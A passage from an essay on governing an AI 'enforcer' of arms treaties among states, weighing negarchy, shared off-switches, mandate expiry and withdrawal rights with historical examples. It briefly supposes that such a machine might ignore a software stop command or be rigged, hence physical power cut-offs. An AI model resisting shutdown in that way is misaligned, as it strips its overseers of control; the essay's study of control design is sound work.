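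No state has to fear such a machine's weapons, but the machine also does little to deter a state that wants to break its promise. Kant admitted that war could break out at any time. The League of Nations, which worked on similar lines, had few means of compelling a great power. In February 1933 its Assembly condemned Japan's conduct in Manchuria. Japan gave notice a month later that it was leaving the League, and kept its army in Manchuria.

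In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people are insecure both under anarchy, where nobody restrains their neighbours, and under hierarchy, where nobody restrains their ruler. He calls the alternative "negarchy", a system in which the members restrain one another and the central authority. His main example is the United States before the Civil War, when the states had their own militias and the federal army was small. Under a similar arrangement, A and B would keep some of their own weapons, and the enforcer would control only what it needed to impose modest penalties.

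This would prevent the enforcer from becoming dominant, so the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* would not apply to it. But states able to resist a bad enforcer can also resist a good one. In 1861 the Southern states used their militias against the federal government to protect slavery, and the war that followed killed more than 600,000 people. If A were armed, it could defy even a fair verdict, and the other states might have to choose between giving way and fighting.

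Shared off-switches would be quicker to use than an army. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states will deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. In a multi-sovereign version of this deterrence, an international body would oversee most of the world's advanced AI computing at a few secure sites. The body could halt dangerous work by cutting off computing power, and every member state would also have its own means of stopping it, so no single government could turn the body against the rest.

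Careless use of such switches would often interrupt enforcement. If each of five states has a 2 percent chance of wrongly using its switch in any month, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in a year is about 70 percent. A state that the enforcer has just accused would be even more likely to use its switch. To reduce the damage, the states could let any one of them stop the machine for three days but require a majority to extend the pause. A cheating state would then gain three days, which is enough to move some launchers but not to build many. The switches would also have to cut the power physically, in a place the machine could not reach, because a switch that sends the machine an instruction works only if the machine follows it.

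An expiry date ends the enforcer's mandate without anyone having to act, and it gives states the public signal that Fearon's citizens need. But an expiry date that comes too soon can recreate the original problem. If A could let the mandate expire next year, B would have the same reason to attack now as in the first example. So the mandate must last until the shift in power is over, or a majority that A doesn't control must decide whether to renew it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. A term that long would be a serious problem if the enforcer turned out to be faulty in its second year.

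States could also keep the right to leave. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast 1997), an early draft of the pair's work on federations, finds that a central government takes more from its members when they would lose more by leaving. If states would lose little by leaving, whoever runs the enforcer would have a reason to treat them all well, but a state could also leave just before it cheats. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and North Korea left before it tested a nuclear bomb.

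A longer notice period helps the states that stay. Suppose A would need six months after leaving to build enough launchers to threaten B, and B would need a year to build up its defences. If A has to give six months' notice and B is allowed to start preparing at once, B will be ready in time. But if B wants to leave because it has found that A rigged the machine, waiting six months could be disastrous.

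The treaty could reduce this conflict by letting a state leave the enforcer sooner than the limit on launchers. A state that gave notice would be free of the machine's penalties immediately but would have to keep to 100 launchers for another six months, while the other states checked by satellite. B could then escape a rigged machine at once. But if A misused the same right and started building launchers during those six months, the machine could no longer punish it, and the other states would have to respond themselves.
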